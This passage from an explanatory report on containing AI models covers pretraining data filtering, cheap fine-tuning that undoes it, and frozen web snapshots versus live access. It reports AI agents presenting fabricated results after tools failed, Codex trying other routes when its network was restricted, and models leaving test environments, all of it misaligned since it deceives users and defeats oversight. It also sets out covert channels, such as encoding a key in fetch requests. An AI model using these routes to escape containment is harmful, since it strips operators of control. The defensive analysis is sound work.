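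Actual rates are similar. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rerouting in about 8% of its test tasks for Fable 5, mostly science questions, and cites Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions trigger it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%. Nearly all of these refusals were presumably false alarms, because the questions came from an academic exam.

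Some answers are much easier to check than others. Software can compare a recommended dose with the permitted range for that drug, and staff can run a new program on an isolated machine before installing it. The program may still behave differently after installation, so a successful test is only partial evidence that it is safe. Persuasion is harder to judge because an accurate, well-argued answer can look the same whether the model is informing the reader or steering them. A user can also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will miss the pattern.

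An operator can also restrict the form of the answer. If the hospital's model may only choose from a list of 16 approved treatments, each answer carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A 500-word explanation carries roughly 3,000 bits, using the common estimate of one bit per letter of English. Four bits leave almost no room for persuasion or hidden code, but the model can still choose the wrong treatment. The restriction also removes the explanation a doctor would use to check the choice.

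Another approach is to control who can ask. Anthropic gives vetted security teams and life-science researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, because many of their legitimate questions would otherwise trigger the classifiers. Vetting screens for bad intentions, which a classifier can only estimate from the text. It protects less against mistaken answers, because an honest researcher can still follow bad advice.

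Disconnecting a model can weaken the review of its answers. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and a company that sees many customers' requests can notice patterns that one customer cannot. If the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own server, no outside company watches for misuse, and anyone who controls the server can remove the filters. For business customers, Anthropic plans automated monitoring of data stored on the customer's own systems. An isolated operator would need similar monitoring inside the boundary and staff to act on its warnings.

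## What removing material from the training corpus achieves

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights by removing dangerous subjects from the training corpus. If this fully succeeded, reviewing the model's answers would matter less.

People call a corpus "curated" whether somebody has left out dangerous subjects or only checked it for tampering. Checking for tampering won't remove a genuine, correctly signed paper on a dangerous virus, and filtering out dangerous subjects won't remove a planted lie about a politician. Filtering by subject is meant to reduce the risk of harm from a model's answers, and cutting the network connection removes almost none of that risk.

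### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers run a quick test on all of them and a better one on those that look suspicious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. It first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This step cleared about 92% of documents. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimates how likely each remaining document is to concern the unwanted subject, so a textbook chapter might contain several listed terms and still pass. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

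A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. In tests, the word list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, so about half of what it flagged was harmless. More than a third of the test documents concerned the unwanted subject. That share is far smaller on the web, so precision there would be lower.

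A filter that misses only a small share of dangerous documents can still leave many of them in a very large corpus. Suppose 400,000 of 400 million documents are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 4,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it discards about 4 million, or about ten for every dangerous one it removes. A stricter setting would leave fewer dangerous documents but discard more harmless ones.

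The effect of the 4,000 missed documents depends on how often they repeat the same facts. If the filter misses each document independently with a 1% probability, a fact that appears in 20 documents has an 18% chance of surviving (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a fact that appears in 200 has an 87% chance. Filtering therefore removes obscure facts much more reliably than widely repeated ones.

About 250 poisoned documents have been found to be enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) warns that larger models will need more accurate filters if the number of missed documents needed to teach a model the filtered material is also roughly constant. But every poisoned document in that experiment taught the same behaviour, whereas a scientific subject consists of many separate facts. Teaching a model a whole subject would probably take more missed documents, and nobody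 has measured how many for a leading model.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and others on a filtered one. To avoid working with hazardous information, the team tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Three other models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the team left those questions out of the main multiple-choice test. In a harder version of the exam, the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

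| Training corpus | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered with the word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test, so the filtered models were close to chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, the better filter only halved the margin above chance, from 18 points to 9. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But all these models were weak by current standards, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the full exam.

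The team then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subject by fine-tuning them on papers about it. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid that kind of suppression, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores.

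*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing information alone explains why a model trained without certain material is hard to teach that material later, because how a model represents what it has learned also affects how quickly it learns more.

Replacing the missing facts with false ones did not help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the last stage of training, and this often raised the models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

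### Anthropic's filter and larger models

Anthropic tested a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filter cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filter caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. By the same measure, the better filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the margin on multiple-choice questions, although the two studies used different models and questions.

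Another of Anthropic's filters failed. It used a small classifier followed by a large model with written instructions, which had been the most accurate classifier on the company's test documents. The model trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages. A filter's measured error rate may therefore be misleading, and a developer has to train a model on the filtered corpus to find out whether the filter works.

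*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering has more effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed only the medical words and phrases within documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Removing words and phrases made the models slightly worse at biology but not at more distant subjects.

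*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

Filtered models can improve with size even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. They measured how well each model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. If the danger begins at a fixed level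 of ability, a large filtered model could reach it even while far behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

All these models are small compared with leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Companies disclose little about their own filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. A corpus described as "filtered for safety"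 can therefore still contain a great deal of dangerous science.

### Models whose text stops at a date

Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a certain date. This tests the effect of missing data more clearly, because it is usually easier to agree on when an event happened than on whether a document is dangerous.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 dated historical events. One test measures surprise, meaning how low a probability a model gives to the words describing each event. Surprise begins to rise around a model's cutoff date and stays higher for later events, as one would expect if the model had not been trained on text about them.

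A single modern account of an old event can leak later knowledge into the corpus. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a date-limited model for classical Chinese, reports using a language model to sort books by date. This sorting is also a filter, so it can make the same two kinds of error.

Historical events are also an easy case for this method. Nobody could have worked out the result of a 1920 election from newspapers printed in 1913, but a scientist in 1913 could have worked out some of the chemistry of 1920. Date-limited models therefore show that removing text keeps a model from learning particular facts, but they are weaker evidence that it leaves a model unable to rediscover a technique.

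### Filtered models with access to search

A filtered model can use the missing facts once somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. The summaries were supposed to make the answers obvious even to a non-expert, so the test measures reading more than expertise. It doesn't show that a filtered model could complete a long laboratory project from a set of papers.

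Search can supply such a passage, which makes filtering and disconnection depend on each other. Let k be the probability that a fact is in the weights and s the probability that the model finds it by searching. If the two are independent, then

P(model has the fact) = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − s)

Suppose k is 90% without a filter and 10% with one, and live search finds the fact 80% of the time.

| | With live search | Without search |
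|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 98% | 90% |
| Filtered corpus | 82% | 10% |

Filtering alone lowers the probability by 16 percentage points, and disconnecting alone lowers it by 8. Doing both lowers it by 88. About 10% of the original probability remains after both measures, whereas multiplying the fractions that remain after each one alone (84% for filtering and 92% for disconnecting) would predict 77%. A risk estimate can therefore be badly wrong if the analyst assumes that each safeguard works independently of the others.

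An operator who cuts off live search but keeps a cached index has to filter the index as well as the training corpus, because a stored page can state a removed fact as clearly as a live one. The same applies to a local collection like the hospital's, whose articles on infectious disease may contain what the model's developer took out. A user can also paste a passage containing the removed material into a question, and filtering the operator's documents doesn't prevent that.

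O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the facts without a model, so a model that only repeats them adds little. This is a fair point about a single fact on a public page, but it is less reassuring when the facts are scattered over many technical papers, because a model could find, combine and explain them far faster than a novice could.

A connected model needs monitoring or training to keep it from misusing what it finds. Filtering can still help because these safeguards are imperfect, though it would arguably be redundant if they worked reliably, since they should then protect an unfiltered model too. Filtering can also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitor more text to examine.

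Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, it prevented models from using the supplied summaries, which filtering could not do. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summary.

### Inference from neighbouring science

People discovered every dangerous technique without reading about it, so a capable model might rediscover removed techniques from the science left in the corpus. Models can already infer some facts that no training document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passes a filter.

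Protein models trained without any viral proteins still improved at predicting viral mutations as they grew, making 36% of the gain that unfiltered models made. Some of this improvement may come from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants. Evo 2 has some ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, but the correlation is only about 0.2, which Princeton CITP considers far too low for reliable misuse.

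The problem is clearer in image models. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones. In one set of experiments the rate was 16.6%, and it rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe images. An image model can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, but a precise scientific fact is harder to assemble by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour.

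Chen and colleagues propose removing papers from the training corpus that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. This might keep a model from knowing how particular monitoring systems work. It probably wouldn't remove the persistence that led models to leave their test environments in 2026, since practice on difficult tasks can produce persistence without those papers.

### Retraining by others

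Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further on the missing material. In the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim was too strong, because the model had withstood further training on only 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount in its original training text. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that this is not a large amount. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would now cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable data.

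Their own filter was no more durable. Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to deter a serious attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that getting the data may be harder than getting the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. Their argument is stronger for expert knowledge about weapons than for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases.

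A developer can also make retraining slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters, trained without these extra steps, needed retraining on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With the extra steps, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

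That is still under 1% of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The results probably differ so much because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which depends partly on vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models' answers to factual questions.

Retraining is a smaller concern when a model's weights stay inside a containment boundary, because users can ask the model questions but cannot change it. Filtering then has to withstand only what users can put into a prompt. If somebody steals the weights, filtering gives the same limited protection as for a published model.

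### Researchers who need the missing material

Some of the knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon also helps others make vaccines, and people who defend computer networks need to understand attacks. Filtering out this knowledge withholds it from all of them. General tests may not show the loss because few of their questions concern the removed subject.

Developers could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer could add the removed material to a finished model without restarting training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the model filtered and giving trusted users a database of the missing documents. This relies on the model's ability to use documents it wasn't trained on, which also undermines filtering when a model can search the web.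 The operator can withdraw the knowledge by disconnecting the database, which isn't possible with knowledge in the weights.

Roland and colleagues built a model with removable parts. During training, text on each sensitive subject mainly changes a small module reserved for that subject, and the operator can switch the module off for users who don't need it. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Switching a module off removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and one training run replaced the five that separate filtered models would have required. The complete model still contains the dangerous knowledge, so the operator has to protect its weights and prevent untrusted users, or the model itself, from switching the modules back on.

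## What a snapshot costs in usefulness, and how it is refreshed

A frozen collection leaves out everything published after it was copied, whatever its subject. If the hospital copied its articles on 1 March, its model cannot find a drug warning issued on 10 March until somebody imports it. How much this matters depends on the task. Several research teams have measured the loss of usefulness by replacing the live web with stored pages.

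### Tests on a stored web

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, around a fixed collection of documents. An OpenAI model looked for web pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether those pages were enough to answer each question and searching for others when they were not. The team added pages on similar subjects as distractions. The finished test has 100,195 documents and 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

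GPT-5 correctly answered 26.2% of the questions without search and 59.9% with live Google search. On the frozen collection, it scored 55.9% with a search program that matches keywords and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. The choice of search program therefore mattered more than whether the pages were live. But the frozen collection had an advantage, because the team dropped questions whose supporting pages it could not collect or verify. An operator who copies pages before knowing what people will ask cannot be sure the copy will include the pages they will need.

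A bigger collection also makes the right page harder to find. For the first version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) enlarged their collection to 9.77 million documents, nearly a hundred times its original size. With the better search program, one small model's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that the larger collection would not change their findings, but they ran the full test on only two weak models.

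Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) compared live and stored pages more directly in *Deep Research Bench*. About 40% of the 89 tasks came from research for clients of their company, FutureSearch. In one task, an agent has to find a reliable figure for medical device recalls in the United States. The team stored thousands of pages for each task, with a median of about 111,000 per task for the type of task that needed the most evidence.

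Nine of the eleven models scored lower on the stored pages than on the live web. The average fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of about 8%, and the ranking stayed broadly the same. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since each task was run only twice, and gaps in the collection probably explain part of it. The team used a public web archive to fill gaps, but most news sites block that archive's crawler. A missing page can also raise scores if it would have misled the agent.

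Newer models have since improved by more than this loss. On FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, which covers 169 tasks with stored pages, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.452 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months later, scored 0.553. Freezing the pages had lowered o3's score by about 0.05 in the original comparison, about half of Opus 4.6's gain over o3.

Forecasting is much more sensitive to the date of the copy. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict 330 news events from January to March 2026, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. The agents could search an archive of 7.36 million news articles, and the software released each day's articles only when the simulation reached that day. GPT-5.5 finished with 24.8% of its top predictions correct, compared with 17.9% when the archive was frozen at the start. The articles released during the simulation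 made up only about 3% of the archive.

| Test and model | Live or updated pages | Frozen pages | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5, keyword search | 59.9% | 55.9% | 93% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5, search by meaning | 59.9% | 70.1% | 117% |
| Deep Research Bench, o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 90% |
| Deep Research Bench, average of 11 models | 0.39 | 0.35 | 92% |
| FutureSim, GPT-5.5 | 24.8% | 17.9% | 72% |

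### Getting the same result twice

Researchers built these collections mainly to make tests repeatable, which is difficult on the live web. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses a commercial search service whose index and ranking method are secret, and acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a run exactly. It advises researchers to store the service's responses and replay them. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites' bot checks interfere with live tests.

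*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports how much search results changed when the same questions were sent to a live search service again after about three months. Ignoring order, the top three results overlapped by 0.47 for one set of questions and 0.40 for another, where 1 means identical pages and 0 means none in common. The quality of the evidence changed less than the pages did, so a user might notice little difference, but a researcher who tested two models three months apart would be giving them different material.

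A fixed collection removes this variation. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) supplies both search results and full pages from stored copies, because the live page may have changed or disappeared since the crawl. A fixed collection is useful for containment as well as research, because if a model does something alarming, the operator can rerun the task with the same documents and change one thing at a time.

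However, the date limit must actually keep out later information. Goel and colleagues tried a commercial search service with a date filter before they settled on their own archive. When the simulated date was 30 January, the filter let through a page dated 9 January that gave the medal winners of a ski race held in February, because somebody had updated the page after its listed date.

Newer models are also trained on later data, which may include the answers a snapshot is meant to hide. FutureSearch's largest forecasting test has 2,386 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, explains that agents search a frozen copy of the internet so that they cannot look up the answers, and that researchers can score them immediately. But Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the date of the questions. FutureSearch asked it about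 five hard-to-guess events from that month, and it got none right. FutureSearch found no leak in that check or several others. Researchers will still have to replace the questions and the pages as models are trained on later data.

### Which tasks lose most

The loss depends on how often the facts behind a task change. Suppose a fact changes at random, on average once every m days, and the operator replaces the copy every T days. The share of the time for which the stored version is out of date is

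1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

The intervals between changes in this table are invented.

| Kind of fact | Average time between changes | Out of date with a monthly copy | Out of date with a weekly copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guideline | 2 years | 2% | 0.5% |
| Current version of a software library | 2 weeks | 59% | 21% |
| Developing news story | 1 day | 97% | 86% |

A snapshot is nearly as useful as live access for mathematics, because a proved theorem stays proved, though a model may waste effort on a problem that somebody solved after the snapshot was taken. A snapshot also works nearly as well for settled literature, such as the history of a disease or the chemistry of an established drug.

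A snapshot also suits work on an existing code base, since the files, the tests and the right versions of the software can all sit inside the sandbox. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, each with a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, but they could not download anything and had no other network access. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable. One of its designs for an electric aircraft matched that estimate. So agents can do substantial engineering under these conditions. But the team chose tasks that public work does not solve, so live access might help more with ordinary engineering, where somebody has often published the answer.

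Snapshots handle new software versions poorly. Fathima (2026), in *Codex Web Search vs Firecrawl*, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent for the latest changes to a library. The agent searched its default cached index and gave a detailed but wrong answer, because the library had changed substantially three weeks earlier. This is one anecdote, from the blog of a company that sells live web search. Still, a copy replaced every 30 days would miss a three-week-old change about 30% of the time.

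Outdated data is a more serious problem for security patches, since a model working from an old copy may recommend a software version with a known flaw. A model cannot carry out transactions, such as booking an appointment or paying an invoice, from stored pages, and refreshing the pages more often doesn't help.

### When a model invents what it cannot reach

A model that cannot reach a source may invent its contents, whereas an out-of-date answer at least comes from a real document. According to a bug report cited by Fathima, when Codex's network access was restricted, it failed to ask for permission, tried other routes and finally presented made-up data as search results.

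Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied such failures by giving four agents tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately making tools fail in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended with a correct recovery and 6% to 26% with a wrong answer stated as fact. Agents typically accepted the faulty data when they first received it and built their answers on it. Adding a second program that checked claims against what the tools had returned cut these fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. The figures combine nine types of fault, so they don't show how often a missing page alone would lead an agent to fabricate an answer.

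According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), when a necessary tool is unavailable, an agent should report the failure and either stop or label the parts of its answer that nobody can verify. A simple instruction can make this more likely. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools responded but returned nothing usable. Adding one sentence reduced dishonest answers by an order of magnitude because it gave the model something to do instead of answering.

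FutureSearch's system silently drops any search result it has no stored copy of, so its results look like those of an ordinary search. An agent therefore cannot tell whether a missing page was never stored or doesn't exist. For the hospital, it would be safer to return a notice that the collection ends on 1 March and doesn't include the requested document.

### How often to open the boundary

A copy that the operator replaces every month is on average about 15 days old, and 30 days old just before the next import. If staff hold each copy for a week of checks, both figures rise by seven days. Each import also briefly opens the containment boundary, so halving the average age requires twice as many openings.

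Part of the risk comes from the opening itself, such as an infected disk or a connection that somebody forgets to close. Another part comes from the documents, any of which may contain something harmful. If a is the expected number of incidents per import, b the number per document, n the number of imports a year and D the number of documents a year, then

expected incidents a year = a × n + b × D

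The next table assumes that a is 1 in 1,000, b is 1 in 1,000,000 and the hospital imports 12,000 new documents a year. The values are invented.

| Interval between imports | Average age of the copy | Imports a year | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Half a day | 365 | 0.377 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 52 | 0.064 |
| 1 month | 15 days | 12 | 0.024 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 | 0.013 |

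Moving from daily to monthly imports removes about 94% of the expected incidents. Moving from monthly to yearly removes only another 3% of the original total, and raises the average age of the data from 15 days to six months. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the documents themselves, which arrive however rarely imports happen. At that point, better checking or a smaller collection would reduce risk more than a longer interval would. Automating the import would save staff time, but it might raise the risk from each import (a) because nobody would be watching the transfer.

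### Scheduled copies, approved requests and automatic fetching

With scheduled copies, the operator decides in advance what to import and when. Nothing the model does affects the import, so the import cannot carry a message from the model to the outside. The drawback is that staff check many documents the model never opens and may still leave out the one it needs.

Under the second arrangement, the model or its user asks for a particular item and a person approves the request. This brings in less material, and sooner. But the choice of item can convey information to anyone who sees what the operator fetches. Choosing one page out of 100,000 can convey log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, so sixteen requests could send a 256-bit encryption key. A reviewer would have no obvious reason to refuse any of them. The operator can reduce the leak by fetching in bulk, for instance by importing every new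 article from a journal when the model asks for one.

Automatic fetching can refresh a snapshot with no person involved. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific safety risks, stores the result of every web search it makes and contacts the live service only when a search is missing from the store. This suits a test because anyone who repeats it with the same searches gets the same results without going online. But the same design would give a confined model live access, since the model could always write a search that wasn't in the store.

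FutureSearch's system gives its agents frozen pages to read, but it sends every query to a live search service to find out which pages to offer. That suits a research test. If the system were used for containment, the queries would leave an outgoing path open, and the order of the results could still reflect events after the pages were copied.

A snapshot becomes a slow live connection when the model can influence what is imported and can read it before the task ends. The length of the task therefore matters as much as the speed of the import. A package store that fetches requested items every night is effectively frozen for a model that answers in five minutes, but for an agent that works for several days it is a two-way link with a delay of up to one night. Adding a human reviewer makes this link safer but does not remove it.

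### The pressure to reconnect

People who work with a stale copy have a reason to get around it. After her experience with the changelog, Fathima switched off Codex's cached search and connected the agent to her company's live service, and her article explains how to do this with two lines of settings. She also complains about getting short extracts instead of full pages and being limited to four queries per call, so age is only one of the things that can make a restricted search frustrating. An operator who offers a good search program over a well-chosen collection would give people less reason to bypass it.

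The risks from exceptions also add up. One approved website or extra connector may seem harmless, and the person who asks for it can usually name a benefit, while the risk is small and nobody has measured it. If each exception had an independent 2% chance a year of giving a model a way out, twenty would together have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). A team that judged each request on its own could approve all twenty without making an obvious mistake. If every exception had an expiry date, somebody would have to justify renewing it.

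AI companies face the same pressure on a larger scale. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it had paused its leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined the workloads one at a time. Many workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that isolation had delayed that research too.

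Competition puts pressure on developers to avoid such delays. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the release could be delayed. The measures OpenAI listed included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and more monitoring. Its statements don't separate the effect of losing web access from the effects of the other measures. Constantin reported in October that OpenAI had nevertheless removed live web access from its most advanced training.

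### Corrections and patches

Some arguments for reconnecting a model to the network are about safety. A model with live access can find yesterday's drug recall or a journal's retraction of an article, and it can choose a software version without a known flaw. If a hospital's model relies on frozen data and recommends a drug that regulators recalled last week, the lack of live access has contributed to any harm that results.

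Most of these benefits require fresh data, which the operator can deliver without giving the model a connection. The FutureSim agents had no web access, so every improvement they made from new articles came through a daily delivery that they could not influence. The hospital could subscribe to recall notices and import them the same day through a one-way device, while leaving ordinary articles for the monthly copy. Staff can install security patches on the machines in the same way. Only a few kinds of data should qualify for same-day import, because a malicious update can also look urgent.

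Fresh information helps only if the model uses it. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% when it updated its predictions as the news arrived. It reached 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the answer became known, even though it had no extra news and only looked again at the articles already available. In another experiment, the team started several models from a weak set of predictions, and none corrected it enough to do better than making no prediction, which a live connection would not have fixed.

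The case for live access is strongest when nobody could have foreseen what the model would need. A doctor may ask about a rare poisoning that no subscription covers, and the patient could die if the doctor has to wait a day for an approved import. But the doctor can search the web on another computer and give the model the relevant page. This takes a few minutes and brings in one document that a person has chosen. It works less well for an agent that runs overnight or needs hundreds of such pages, and operators will find it hardest to keep a frozen collection for those uses.
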